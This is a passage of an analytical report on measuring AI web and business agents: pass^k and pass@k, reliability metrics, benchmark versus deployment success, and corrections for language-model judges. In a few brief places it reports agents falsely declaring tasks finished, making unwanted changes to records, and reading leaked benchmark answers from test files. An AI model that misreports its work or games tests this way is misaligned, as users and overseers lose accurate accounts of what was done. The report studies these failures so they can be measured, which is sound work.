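Clearer instructions raised pass^3 for all three models, although the gain for Kimi was small. The researchers wrote these instructions using information from the program that checks the result. Customers don't have that information, so part of the gain may come from correcting a mismatch between the original wording and the checker. But customers' requests are often vague too, and an agent that interprets the same request differently each time will sometimes succeed and sometimes fail.

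### Twenty runs of business tasks

Li and colleagues' ThinkingBox test has 507 tasks, such as changing a hotel booking or processing an insurance claim. The agent talks to a simulated user and calls functions that change business records. Like τ-bench, it is not a web test. A program compares the final records with the correct ones, so the result doesn't depend on the agent's account of its work. Each model attempted each task 20 times. The simulated user is also a language model, so its wording varied between runs, as a real customer's would.

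The pass^20 column counts the tasks on which all 20 runs succeeded. These counts are lower than most published pass^20 figures, which come from raising each task's success rate to the 20th power. That method gives a task with 19 successes in 20 runs a score of 0.95²⁰, or about 0.36, instead of zero.

| Model | Mean success rate | pass^20 | pass@20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% | 79.1% |
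| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 25.2% | 91.1% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 61.9% | 16.2% | 86.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 59.2% | 20.1% | 88.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 45.6% | 71.0% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 13.4% | 93.9% |

GPT-6 Astra ranks fifth by mean success rate but second by pass^20. It completed 231 tasks every time and never completed 147 others, so most of its results were predictable. GPT-5.4 had a higher mean success rate but completed only 128 tasks every time. The ranking by pass@20 is nearly the reverse of the ranking by pass^20, with Kimi-K3 first and GPT-6 Astra last of the six.

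The ranking of GPT-5.4 and GPT-6 Astra changes after very few runs. The published confidence intervals give a rough estimate of how much each model's success rate varies between tasks. Adding that variance to the square of the mean success rate gives pass^2, which is about 55% for both models. GPT-5.4 is therefore the better choice for a buyer who needs one success, and GPT-6 Astra is probably better for one who needs three or more in a row. These results are for function calls, so the two models may rank differently on websites.

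### Twelve measures of reliability

An agent can be unreliable in ways that pass^k doesn't capture. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor et al., 2026) proposes twelve reliability metrics in four groups.

| Group | What the metrics measure |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs have the same outcome, use the same kinds of action, take them in the same order, and need similar amounts of time and money |
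| Robustness | How much success remains after tool faults, changes to data formats and tools, or rewording of the instruction |
| Predictability | Whether the agent's stated confidence matches its success rate (calibration), whether it is higher for successes than for failures (discrimination), and how accurate it is overall (the Brier score) |
| Safety | How often the agent avoids breaking a rule, and how serious the violations are |

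The researchers ran 14 models on 26 tasks from τ-bench and on GAIA, whose 165 tasks require web browsing, file handling and multi-step reasoning. For the consistency metrics, they ran each model five times on each task. GAIA is partly a web test, but agents have to give answers rather than place orders or make bookings.

The metric closest to pass^k is outcome consistency. The preprint's formula gave a score of zero to every task with mixed results, and Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which now covers 15 agents, corrects this. If p is the share of a task's runs that succeeded, the corrected score is

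outcome consistency = (2p − 1)²

The score is 1 if all runs of a task end the same way and 0 if half of them succeed. A task with four successes in five runs scores 0.36.

Always failing also earns a perfect score, so a consistent agent isn't necessarily a good one. On the tracker, an agent with 16.7% accuracy has an outcome consistency of 0.80, while one with 66.5% accuracy has only 0.69. But the two published numbers can be combined. Since (2p − 1)² = 1 − 4(p − p²), averaging over tasks gives

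pass^2 ≈ accuracy − (1 − outcome consistency) / 4

The first agent would therefore succeed twice in a row on about 12% of tasks and the second on about 59%. Both estimates are slightly high because they come from squaring an observed rate, as in the earlier shortcut.

Consistency can get worse as models grow. Rabanser and colleagues found that smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones from the same family, and suggest that this is because larger models know more ways to solve a task. Most models coped well with injected faults, but many were sensitive to rewording. Princeton University reports that newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, are clearly more accurate than their predecessors but hardly more reliable. The ThinkingBox results for Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra suggest that this may have changed for some later models, but those results come from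 a different test.

The predictability metrics matter most when a person can check some of the agent's work. Suppose an agent fails on 10% of bookings, and nearly all the failures are among the 20% of bookings it is least confident about. A travel company could check that 20% by hand and catch most of the errors. If the agent were equally confident in its good and bad bookings, the company would have to check them all. On GAIA, newer models were mostly worse at separating their successes from their failures.

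### Choosing a measure for each use

The mean success rate is the right measure for a single request. A customer who asks once would succeed about 58% of the time if the requests resembled the test tasks, so neither the 78% nor the 36% from the ten OSWorld runs would be a good forecast. If a product automatically retries a failed attempt before answering, the tester should count the whole sequence as one run.

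pass^k suits a job that runs unattended every day and in which one failure spoils the series. Suppose an agent checks a company's travelers in for their flights each morning. If each day's run has an independent 99% chance of success, the chance of 30 clean days is 0.99³⁰, or 74%. A job that can tolerate an occasional miss, such as recording a daily hotel price, needs only the mean rate, which at 99% implies one missed price every 100 days.

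High values of pass^k are hard to prove. Twenty successes in 20 runs of one job are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true success rate as low as 86%. At that rate, a job that runs once a day has about a 1% chance of going 30 days without a failure. To show with the same confidence that this chance is at least 90%, the tester would need about 850 runs without a failure. For most jobs, it is easier to add a check that detects failures and alerts someone.

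pass@k is the right measure when the agent can try again and a dependable check identifies a correct result. On a simulated shop, a program can inspect the order after each attempt. On a live site, the agent often has only its own impression, and on ThinkingBox this would have been a poor guide. Li and colleagues looked at 79,853 failed runs and found that 67% had ended normally after changing some record, with no error in the last response from the system.

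Suppose an agent succeeds in half of its independent attempts and can try up to three times, stopping when a check accepts the result. With a perfect check, it would eventually succeed 87.5% of the time. If the check accepts every success but also 67% of the failures, the agent will often stop at a wrong result and succeed only about 60% of the time, losing most of the benefit of the retries.

Using pass@k to predict success with retries also means assuming that a failed attempt has no lasting effects. Testers reset the environment between runs, but in deployment a wrong airline booking remains when the agent tries again. The second attempt could produce a correct booking and leave the customer paying for two. In 43% of the failed ThinkingBox runs, the agent had made at least one extra, unwanted change. pass@k is therefore a safer guide for searches than for purchases, unless the product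 completes the final step only after a check has passed.

Feedback can make a retry more useful. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues allowed up to five retries after a failure. Kimi's mean success rate rose from 50.8% to 62.3% when the agent was told only that it had failed, and to 72.7% when a simulated user also explained what was wrong. Both setups used the benchmark's own checker to detect failures, so the results show what retries could achieve with a dependable check.

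### What more runs cannot fix

Runs made on the same day use nearly the same version of a website, so an agent completing a task 30 times on Monday is weak evidence of how it will do over the next 30 days. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the site will change during the month in a way that breaks the agent. The chance of a month without failures is then at most 90%, however well Monday's runs went. Sites can also change during a test. While Ramesh and colleagues were running theirs, the game store Steam renamed the menu entry that leads to its cookie settings.

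Running the job once a day for a month includes such changes, but it samples only one month. A redesign during that month will make the agent look worse than usual, and a month with few changes will make it look better. Rabanser and colleagues recommend rerunning tests at regular intervals for this reason.

Reruns also begin from the same starting state, whereas customers' accounts differ. Ramesh and colleagues tested 62 tasks twice with the same instruction, starting once with the relevant settings on and once with them off. Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 41 tasks with the settings initially on and 30 with them off, but only 22 in both cases. Agents often clicked a switch that was already in the right position, undoing the setting the user wanted. A tester who repeated only one version of each task would not have learned how much the result depends on the starting state.

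Errors in a test recur in every run, so a correct agent can fail each time if the answer key is wrong. Of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, 24 had faults such as wrong answers or ambiguous instructions, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26. Leaked answers can also distort results, because an agent that finds the answer in every run will appear perfectly reliable. Princeton University discovered that agents could read GAIA's answers in a file on the test machine or find copies online, and has since blocked both routes.

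Running each task more times doesn't correct for an unrepresentative set of tasks. If a test has too many easy searches and too few bookings, running every task 100 times only gives a more precise estimate of a success rate that is too high.

Repeating tasks uses runs that could have gone to new ones. If success rates vary between tasks as much as GPT-5.4's did on ThinkingBox, running 1,000 tasks once each would give the mean success rate a 95% margin of about ±3 points. Using the same 1,000 runs to repeat 100 tasks ten times each would give a margin of about ±7 points. For web agents, the new tasks should also be spread over many sites, since results on the same site tend to be similar. A tester who needs both the mean rate and pass^k can run every task once and repeat a random sample of them. Because the sample is random, its pass^k doesn't need the kind of correction that the WebSP-Eval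 figures needed.

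## What deployment records show about the tests

Every test design covered so far is meant to predict how often an agent gives real users what they asked for. Companies that run agents could check those predictions against their own records. Very little of this evidence is public, and most of what is public concerns agents that don't operate websites.

### The study that would answer the question

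A direct study would keep the versions of about 20 web agents fixed and score them on several tests, such as unseen websites, a simulated shop and live tasks. In the same weeks, it would randomly sample user requests, including those that a site blocks or the user abandons. Twenty agents can't all make the same booking, so each request would go to one agent chosen at random. People would judge every outcome by the same rules. For each test, the average gap between the agents' success rates on the test and in deployment would show how well the test predicts those rates in deployment. The correlation between the agents' rankings on the test and in deployment would show how well it predicts their order.

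With 400 requests per agent, each field success rate would have a 95% margin of error of about ±5 points, and the difference between two agents would have a margin of about ±7. Twenty agents would need 8,000 judged runs, costing about $93,000 at the price Careerflow charges for checking Online-Mind2Web. The operator would also have to let weaker agents handle some customers' requests and show those requests to the judges.

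As of December 2026, no published study appears to compare web agents' test results with their results in deployment. Existing comparisons cover agents that write software, analyze data, serve customers or operate desktop programs. This indirect evidence shows ways in which test and deployment results can diverge, but not how large the gap is for web agents.

### Tests built from real requests

In *K-Bench*, Brueckner, Patel and colleagues (2026) carried out the sampling part of this design for scientific work. They drew 200 sessions at random from about 18,000 on their company's platform, where scientists ask an agent to analyze data or review papers. They gave nine models the first message of each session, unedited and with its attachments. Three language models graded the results out of 10, where 8 means a scientist in the field would accept the work with minor edits.

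Zero, one or two of the nine models averaged at least 8, depending on the judge. The judges largely agreed on the order of the models, but not on which was best. So even with real requests, the choice of judge affected the models' scores more than their ranking.

These scores are still not deployment success rates. The models ran in standard software, without the databases and scientific tools in the company's own product. The researchers also kept only the 178 sessions that all nine models completed, because some models refuse some requests. A refusal is a failure to the user, so a model that refused all 22 excluded requests and did acceptable work on 60% of the others would have a success rate of 53% on the full sample.

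Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) collected 94 tasks from seven companies for *AlphaEval*, rather than sampling a request log. They spent about a month with each company working out what it needed from an agent and how to grade the result. The best combination of model and agent product, Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code, averaged 64.4 out of 100. The same model in OpenAI's Codex averaged 53.5, so one product's deployment record is weak evidence of how well another product will do with the same model.

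Average scores ranged from 62 for technology research to 30 for human resources. In one human-resources task, the agent picks 6 of 24 applicants, and the grader compares its choice with the company's actual interview decisions. If the company interviewed six people, picking at random would score about 25 on average.

Several of the companies raised their standards during the study as agents improved. If a company's users also come to expect more, an unchanged agent may appear to get worse in that company's own records.

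### How companies judge the agents they run

For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 teams that run agents for real users and surveyed 306 practitioners between April and November 2025. Eighty-six of the survey responses were about agents in production or pilot use. The study covers agents of all kinds.

Fifteen of the 20 teams evaluate their agents without a benchmark set, relying on A/B tests, user feedback and monitoring. The other five built their own benchmarks, four of them from existing material such as logs and support tickets. Of the 31 survey respondents who described their evaluation methods, 74% have people check the agent's work and 52% use a language model as a judge.

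The teams mostly described practical obstacles to using benchmarks. Regulated industries have little public data, clients need different tools, and writing expert tasks can take months. This doesn't show that the teams tried benchmarks and found them to be poor predictors. The researchers also found many participants through their own professional networks, so 75% is not an estimate for all companies. The alternatives don't seem to leave companies very confident either. When Lu and colleagues surveyed 27 companies that sell AI products, 63% had low confidence that model updates improved their product.

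An A/B test assigns requests at random to two versions of an agent and compares the outcomes. Because both versions get a similar mix of requests, it is the best of the three methods for ranking versions. But it still needs a reliable way to tell which runs succeeded, and small improvements take a lot of data to detect. A company would need about 1,500 judged requests per version for an 80% chance of detecting a rise in success from 60% to 65%.

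User feedback measures satisfaction only among the people who choose to give it. *How can we assess human-agent interactions?* (Chen, Malhotra and colleagues, 2026), a study of software agents, found that only about 5% of interactions received a rating. If 4% of satisfied users and 10% of disappointed users left a rating, an agent that succeeded 60% of the time would get only 37.5% of its ratings from successful runs. The bias may have been milder in this study, because rated and unrated sessions were mostly similar, although the people who gave ratings sent more messages. Users also can't report errors they haven't noticed, such as a false booking confirmation.

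Monitoring can cover every run, but it often records only what the software can detect, such as error messages, timeouts and whether the agent declared the task finished. Declared completion is a poor measure of success. In *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions*, Yin, Guan and colleagues (2026) tested six web agents on seven simulated sites, with and without controlled changes to the sites. In 75% of the failures, the agent declared the run finished although it had never made a required change. If the same share applied to a booking agent with a 60% success rate, counting declared completions as successes would give a rate of 90%. In *WebPageBench*, the gap between declared and confirmed success also varied with the software around the model, so a company can't correct for the gap by subtracting a standard amount.

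Counting every run that ends as if the work were complete overstates an agent's success rate, and a second check reduces this error without removing it. Zhang, Xu and Chen (2026), in *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?*, studied customer-service agents that change a simulated shop's records by calling functions. In one setup, the model reviewed the last few messages of each run and could reject the result. About 97% of the 229 runs ended as if the work were complete. The reviewer accepted about 54% of all runs, but only 40% of all runs were correct according to the benchmark's own check. The reviewer accepted 48 wrong results and rejected 16 correct ones.

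Some failures become apparent only much later. Pan and colleagues report that feedback on an agent that helps clinicians get insurance approval consists of delayed consequences, such as financial losses and late approvals for patients.

A success rate from company records may also reflect a lot of human help. In the survey by Pan and colleagues, 68% of deployed agents took at most 10 steps before a person intervened. If that person corrects the agent's mistakes, the final result measures how well the two work together. A benchmark that excludes such help could give the same agent a lower success rate and still be no worse a test of its skill.

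### Benchmark gains and user ratings for software agents

Chen and colleagues come closest to a direct study of how test results compare with success in deployment, although their agents write code rather than browse the web. Their experiments on OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, covered more than 36,000 sessions by 15,000 users. In one experiment, they randomly assigned conversations to Claude 3.7 Sonnet or Claude Sonnet 4. A later experiment compared Claude Sonnet 4 with GPT-5. Users could rate each piece of finished work from one to five stars.

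The researchers then sorted the sessions into seven kinds of task and compared the change in ratings with the change on a similar benchmark. A positive figure in the table means the newer model did better.

| Kind of task | Claude 3.7 to Claude 4: ratings | Claude 3.7 to Claude 4: benchmark | Claude 4 to GPT-5: ratings | Claude 4 to GPT-5: benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing code | +24.2% | +22.8% | +4.0% | +21.8% |
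| Fixing automated builds | +20.0% | −4.4% | +24.1% | +28.9% |
| Fixing issues in existing code | +15.7% | +12.4% | +7.5% | +1.8% |
| Fixing vaguely described issues | +14.1% | +9.7% | −6.1% | +15.8% |
| Research | +11.6% | 0.0% | −7.8% | +14.6% |
| Administrative tasks | +4.1% | +2.3% | −4.6% | −0.8% |
| Writing code from scratch | +0.6% | −5.5% | −17.9% | +19.0% |

For the first pair of models, the changes in users' ratings and benchmark scores have a correlation of 0.66. For the second pair, Chen and colleagues report −0.11 in their text and −0.18 beside the data, but the correlation calculated from the data is about +0.3. With only seven kinds of task, even the 0.66 has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.2 to 0.94. The correlations therefore can't show that benchmarks tracked users' ratings for one pair but not for the other.

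They also show only whether ratings rose most on the kinds of task where benchmark scores rose most. Someone choosing a model needs to know which one users will prefer, and the second experiment is more informative about that. GPT-5 beat Claude Sonnet 4 on six of the seven benchmarks, but users rated it 7.8% lower overall, a statistically significant difference. They also preferred Claude on four of the seven kinds of task. The results for individual kinds of task are less certain, because some are based on as few as 35 ratings.

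Part of the disagreement may come from what each method measures. The benchmarks mostly test the agent working alone, whereas users in the study sent a median of 10 messages per session. A model could write correct code more often and still frustrate people when they ask for changes. Sessions with GPT-5 had 32% fewer user messages and 16% fewer uploads of finished code, which Chen and colleagues interpret as users giving up. When a web agent works alone for five minutes and returns with a booking, the user has less conversation to judge, so ratings might follow the agent's success rate more closely.

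### Tasks that users stop delegating

Another weakness of field records is that users decide what to ask for. In *Are We There Yet?*, Kodandaram, Reddy and colleagues (2026) gave eight blind people a GPT-5 agent that operates desktop programs such as Word and Excel. They gave it 1,258 commands over three weeks of ordinary use. The agent completed 52.5% of the commands, made partial progress on another 34% and failed on the rest. Four people judged the outcomes.

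The published 95% interval, 49.8% to 55.3%, is calculated as if every command were independent. But each person gave about 157 commands, and people differ in what they ask for and how they phrase it. If the correlation between commands from the same person were 0.03, the sample would be only as informative as about 220 independent commands, and the margin of error would grow from ±3 to almost ±7 points.

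In interviews after the study, some participants said they had avoided sensitive tasks, such as those involving banking, passwords or personal documents. Some had also stopped delegating the kinds of tasks that kept failing. For example, they avoided similar work in OneNote after the agent had trouble with advanced formatting in Word. Kodandaram and colleagues therefore describe the success rate as conditional on the tasks participants chose to attempt.

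This selection can make an unchanged agent appear to improve. Suppose customers send a web agent 60 searches, of which it completes 80%, and 40 bookings, of which it completes 30%. It completes 60 of the 100 requests. If customers then stop sending it three quarters of the bookings, it completes 51 of 70 requests. Its success rate rises from 60% to 73%, although it completes nine fewer requests.

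Blocked websites would have the same effect. If an agent can't get into an airline's site, customers will probably stop asking it to book there, and the measured admission rate will rise. The bias can also go the other way, since people who come to trust an agent may give it harder jobs.

An A/B test keeps changes over time from distorting the comparison between two versions, but both versions still receive only the requests that users continue to make. If users had stopped requesting bookings because earlier versions failed at them, the test would include few bookings, and a new version's improvement at them would be hard to detect.

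Selection can also favor one model over another. Kodandaram and colleagues later ran the same commands with four other models. Claude Sonnet came second with 48.5%, 4 points behind GPT-5, but the difference was not statistically significant. The participants had spent three weeks learning what GPT-5 could do, so their commands may have suited its strengths.

### Judging benchmarks by what they predict

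In June 2026, Patel and colleagues argued that benchmark designers should stop ranking agents by average score alone and give weight to predictive validity. They define this as the correlation between agents' ranks on a benchmark and their ranks on material outside it. They propose three tests:

- Split the benchmark's tasks at random, rank the agents on one part and see whether the order holds on the other.
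- Leave out a whole category of tasks, such as one type of industrial equipment, and see whether the ranking on the other categories holds there.
- Reword the tasks, rename the objects in them, shift the dates or add irrelevant details, and see whether the ranking survives.

A correlation describes a benchmark across many agents, so it can't by itself rank one agent against another. Patel and colleagues therefore suggest a score for each agent:

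PV = α × (average score) − β × (variation in its rank across the three tests) − γ × (spread of its scores across tasks)

The weights α, β and γ are still to be determined. The last term also needs care when tasks are scored only as pass or fail, because it measures spread by the interquartile range, the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles. This range is 1, the maximum, for an agent that passes 50% of tasks, but 0 for one that passes 20% or 80%. The term would therefore penalize average agents but not bad ones.

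Patel and colleagues support the proposal partly with the unstable execution rankings in the industrial-agent competition described earlier. They also cite rank correlations of 0.32 to 0.85 between six agent benchmarks. In another industrial test, success fell from 80.6% to 48.6% when requests used the vaguer wording of equipment operators. That result concerns the success rate rather than rankings, but it suggests one reason tests with carefully written instructions may overestimate success in the field.

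They say they would consider their position refuted if, among other conditions, rankings inside and outside the benchmark correlated at 0.85 or higher on at least two of the three tests. A lower correlation wouldn't prove them right, because chance can reorder agents with similar scores. The random split serves as a baseline, because if rankings agree no better between two random halves than between two categories of task, the benchmark may have too few tasks.

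Patel and colleagues have not run this experiment at scale, and all their evidence comes from industrial maintenance. They also have no data linking any ranking to results in deployed systems, such as how often operators override the agent, so even a benchmark that passed all three tests would only have predicted scores on other tests.

### The case for benchmark scores

The main counterargument is that a plain benchmark score already carries most of the available information about which agents are better. Zhang and colleagues tested this by predicting which runs would succeed in the simulated shop. They fitted the prediction on five models, using each model's score on a separate short benchmark and three measures of task complexity, and applied it to the sixth. They then added scores from held-out probes, which were separate tests of planning, tool coordination and failure detection.

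The probes added almost nothing to the prediction. The share of variation explained rose from 15.2% to 15.4%, and the chance of rating a random successful run above a random failed one rose from 73.4% to 74.4%. This shows that extra tests don't necessarily improve a forecast, but it is weak evidence against held-out tests in general. The study had only six models, its tool-coordination probe was unreliable, and it predicted success on another benchmark rather than in deployment.

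The published results also allow a direct comparison between the short benchmark and success in the shop without added guidance.

| Model | Short benchmark | Shop tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku | 100% | 0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 95.8% | 66.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 95.8% | 64.4% |
| GLM-4 Air | 87.5% | 44.4% |
| Qwen Turbo | 79.2% | 6.3% |
| GLM-4 Flash | 70.8% | 4.4% |

The correlation between the models' rankings on the benchmark and on the shop tasks is only about 0.1, but the rankings agree almost perfectly if Claude Haiku is excluded. Claude Haiku had fewer matched runs than the other models, and something other than its general ability may have caused its result. Still, a company that chose the model with the highest benchmark score would have bought Claude Haiku, which completed none of the shop tasks. The benchmark also predicted completion rates poorly, since Qwen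 Turbo scored 79% on it and completed 6% of the shop tasks.

Results on the blind users' commands also support rough rankings. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet completed more of them than the open models UI-TARS and Qwen3-VL did. In the OSWorld tests by Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues, models from the same four families fell into the same two groups, but the order within each group was reversed. The model versions and surrounding software may have differed, so this comparison supports only the broad division between stronger and weaker models.

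Companies' choices of model also suggest that benchmark leaders work better in practice. Of the 20 teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed, 17 used closed commercial models, typically after trying the strongest ones available on their own tasks. If the leaders had worked no better, more teams might have chosen cheaper models. But the teams started with the leaders and considered their running costs small, so many may never have tested the alternatives. Some also kept older models because switching to a newer one could break a working product.

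Benchmarks can include tasks that users don't yet delegate, which is a clear advantage over field records. Some of the blind users never asked the agent to do their banking, so a log of their commands can't be used to judge how well it handles that task. A bank that plans to offer such an agent therefore has to start with a test.

Benchmark scores therefore seem useful for excluding weak agents, but much less useful for choosing among strong ones, even when one has a large lead. In the software-agent experiment, GPT-5 scored 19 points higher than Claude Sonnet 4 on the benchmark for writing code from scratch, but its ratings on such tasks were 18% lower.

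### Success rates that operators publish

Operators of web agents publish benchmark scores, but none appear to have published the share of customers' requests their agents complete correctly. A typical example is ODW's launch announcement for its web agent Tessa, which cites 93% on WebVoyager and 54.5% on REAL, a set of copied websites. The REAL score corresponds to 61 of 112 tasks, judged mostly by fixed rules. The two scores differ by almost 39 points for the same product, which shows how little either can establish about its success on customers' requests. *Building Browser Agents* (2025) likewise says that scores such as Browser Use's 89.1% on 586 WebVoyager tasks, which people only partly checked, are limited evidence of reliability in production.

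The amount of human help can matter as much as the number of tasks or the choice of judge. According to the conference organizer AI Engineer, the leading autonomous agent completed about 80% of WebBench's read-only tasks, and OpenAI's Operator completed about the same share with a person supervising it. A company that wants to leave the agent unattended can't treat those results as equal, because Operator might have scored lower without supervision.

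The closest figures for individual users' web tasks come from *ReUseIt* (2025), a small research study that followed its user interviews with repeated runs of each participant's tasks. For one participant, the agent succeeded 45% of the time on a flight task, 85% on a price task and 95% on a news task, an average of 75%. If 80% of that person's requests were about flights and 10% were for each of the other two tasks, the agent would succeed 54% of the time.

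## Calculating a deployment estimate and reporting it beside the benchmark score

Operators publish benchmark scores rather than success rates in deployment, so a company that needs a deployment rate has to calculate it. Before launch, the company can project the rate from benchmark results, the mix of requests it expects and how often sites block the agent. After launch, it can measure the rate on real requests. We illustrate both calculations with an invented booking agent.

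### Adjusting the score for what users ask

Suppose the agent took a benchmark of 500 tasks on sites that admit it. It completed 80% of the 400 tasks that only involve reading, such as finding a fare, and 45% of the 100 tasks that change data on a site, such as making a reservation. Its benchmark success rate is

0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 45% = 73%

The company expects its users to make equal numbers of reading and data-changing requests. With those shares, the rate becomes

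0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 45% = 62.5%

If sites also block 10% of sessions, and each request takes one session, the projected deployment success rate is

0.9 × 62.5% = 56.25%

This is the sum of w × a × p from the definition of deployment success, with the same a for both kinds of request. The projection is almost 17 points below the benchmark score, even though the agent's skill hasn't changed.

Adjusting for the mix of requests requires knowing what users will ask for. Because the agent's two success rates are 35 points apart, every 10-point shift toward data-changing requests lowers the estimated success rate before blocking by 3.5 points. A random sample of 200 past requests would give the mix to within about 7 points, and so the estimate to within about 2.4 points. A company with no past requests to sample should show results for several plausible mixes. With 30% data-changing requests, the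 rate before blocking would be 69.5%, and with 70% it would be 55.5%.

Multiplying by 0.9 assumes that sites block both kinds of request equally often. The projection would be 58% if every blocked session were an attempt to change data and 54.5% if every one were a reading request. Blocking lowers the projection less when it stops requests that the agent would probably have failed anyway. The multiplication also assumes that the benchmark did not already count blocked runs as failures.

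The most doubtful assumption is that the agent succeeds as often on real requests as on benchmark tasks of the same type, whether they involve reading or changing data. Real requests may be vaguer or involve sites with more awkward forms. If both success rates were 10 points lower in deployment, the projection would fall from 56.25% to 47.25%. Running more benchmark tasks can't reveal this problem, because the extra tasks would be worded the same way and come from the same kinds of site.

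Reweighting also makes an estimate less precise. The benchmark rate of 73% has a 95% margin of error of about ±3.7 points, but the reweighted 62.5% has a margin of ±5.3, because half of it depends on only 100 tasks. If the company had known its users' mix of tasks in advance and tested 250 tasks of each kind, the margin would have been ±4.0.

### Choosing the kinds of task

How the tester defines the kinds of task partly determines whether the agent's success rate on each kind is the same in the test and the field. Suppose half of the 100 data-changing tasks were short forms, of which the agent completed 65%, and half were reservations, of which it completed 25%, for an average of 45%. If reservations make up 80% of users' data-changing requests, the agent's success rate on those requests is 0.2 × 65% + 0.8 × 25% = 33%. The rate before blocking then falls from 62.5% to 56.5%, although the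 agent is as good at forms and at reservations as it was in the test.

Sorting tasks by website doesn't solve this problem, because agents can have different strengths on the same site. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (Chung, Byun and colleagues, 2026) presents WebStep, a benchmark of 1,800 tasks on ten simulated sites. Its software records each meaningful action, such as applying a filter, opening an item or submitting a request. For each task, the researchers took a shortest valid solution and checked whether the agent's run included every type of action in that solution.

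On the housing site, OpenAI's computer-use agent was 23.7 points more likely than Qwen3.5 to take a required final action, such as sending a rental request, but 15.6 points less likely to use the filters on tasks where the reference solution used them. A single score for the site would not show that each agent was ahead on one of these measures.

These percentages measure whether an agent took an action, not whether the action was correct. An agent can find the right apartment without filters, or send a request for the wrong one. OpenAI's agent used filters less often than Qwen3.5 but completed 82.2% of all WebStep tasks, compared with 57.9% for Qwen3.5. The percentages therefore can't replace p in a deployment estimate. A company can instead group its test tasks by the actions they require and measure whole-task success in each group.

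An agent's success can also depend on where a site shows the necessary information. The five agents that Chung and colleagues tested were fairly similar at finding the right item when the list of results contained everything they needed, but differed more when they had to open individual pages. If many customers ask about cancellation terms, which hotels often show only on a room's own page, those requests should form a separate group.

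More groups mean fewer tasks in each. Dividing 100 tasks into ten equal groups leaves ten per group, and a success rate near 50% on ten tasks has a margin of about ±31 points. A split changes the estimate only if the agent's success differs between the new groups and their shares differ between the benchmark and the users, so it makes sense to start with a few broad groups and split only those that meet both conditions. The company should fix the groups before it sees the results so that it can't pick the grouping that gives the highest projection.

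### Measuring the rate on real requests

After launch, the company can replace the projection with a measurement. Suppose the agent handles 10,000 requests in a month, including those that sites block, and a language-model judge passes 66% of the runs. People then check a random sample of 200. The judge passed 65% of the sample, but people pass only 56%, so the judge was 9 points too generous. Subtracting this difference from the judge's overall rate gives

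corrected rate = judge's rate on all runs − (judge's rate on sample − people's rate on sample)

= 66% − (65% − 56%) = 57%

The method is a simple case of prediction-powered inference, which combines many cheap but fallible measurements with a few trusted ones. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, give the variance of the corrected rate. In simpler notation, it is

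variance = q(1 − q)/n + (f + g − d²)/m

where q is the judge's pass rate on the n runs without a human check, and m is the number of runs that people checked. In the sample, f is the share of runs that the judge wrongly passed, g is the share it wrongly failed, and d is f − g. The sample here is so small compared with the 10,000 runs that we can use 66% for q and 10,000 for n.

The two pass rates give d, which is 9 points, but the tester also has to count the disagreements to calculate the interval. Suppose the judge wrongly passed 24 of the 200 runs and wrongly failed 6, so that f is 0.12 and g is 0.03. The variance is then 0.00002 + 0.00071 = 0.00073. Its square root is 0.027, so the 95% interval is 57% ± 5.3 points, or about 52% to 62%.

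Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from the 200 human-checked runs. The interval would hardly narrow if the judge scored 100,000 runs instead of 10,000, but the margin would fall to ±3.8 if people checked 400 runs. Without the judge, the company would have only the human result of 56% ± 6.9 and would need people to check about 135 more runs to match the precision it gets with the judge and 200 checks.

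A judge that disagrees with people more often can make the estimate less precise than using no judge. If the judge had wrongly passed 38 runs and wrongly failed 20, its pass rate would still be 9 points too high and the corrected rate would still be 57%, but the margin would be ±7.4 points, wider than with no judge. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, suggests that a judge is worth using if the squared correlation between its scores and people's scores is at least 0.4, and too poor to use if it is below 0.2. The judge with 30 errors has a squared correlation of 0.49, and the one with 58 has 0.16.

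A refinement of the method gives the judge less weight when it is less accurate. For the judge with 30 errors, the best weight is about 0.7, which gives an estimate of 56.7% ± 5.0 points. Chen and colleagues show that, for pass-or-fail verdicts and large samples, no other estimator that uses the same data is more precise.

They also prove that even the simple subtraction is more precise, in large samples, than the correction based on sensitivity and specificity, which gives 57.5% ± 7.1 points on the booking agent's data. However, that correction can be more useful when the success rate has changed since people checked the sample, as Lee and colleagues emphasize. Suppose the agent's true success rate rises to 75% the next month while the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. The judge would pass about 78% of the runs. Subtracting last month's 9 points would give 69%, but the correction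 based on sensitivity and specificity would give the correct 75%. Checking a new random sample is still safer than relying on either old correction.

The sample has to be reasonably large. Arawjo's software package, evalstats, reports no statistics with fewer than 15 human labels. With 15 labels and the same error rates, the booking agent's margin would be about ±19 points, too wide to help much in planning.

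Comparisons between two versions of an agent need the correction too. With 10,000 judged runs per version, the margin on the difference between the raw scores is about ±1.3 points. If the judge's errors raise the new version's score by 2 points relative to the old one's, perhaps because the new version writes more confident messages, the company will see a statistically significant improvement even when both versions succeed equally often.

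The measured 57% is close to the projected 56.25%, but this doesn't prove that the projection's assumptions were right. Suppose the human-checked sample contains 100 requests of each kind, and the agent completed 60% of the reading requests and 52% of the data-changing ones. The projection implied 72% and 40.5%, so it was too high for reading requests and too low for data-changing ones, and the errors happened to cancel. If the mix later shifted to 80% reading requests, the old projection would give 65.7%, but the agent would complete only 58.4%. A company should therefore compare the results for each kind of request as well as the totals.

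### When simulated runs can replace some real ones

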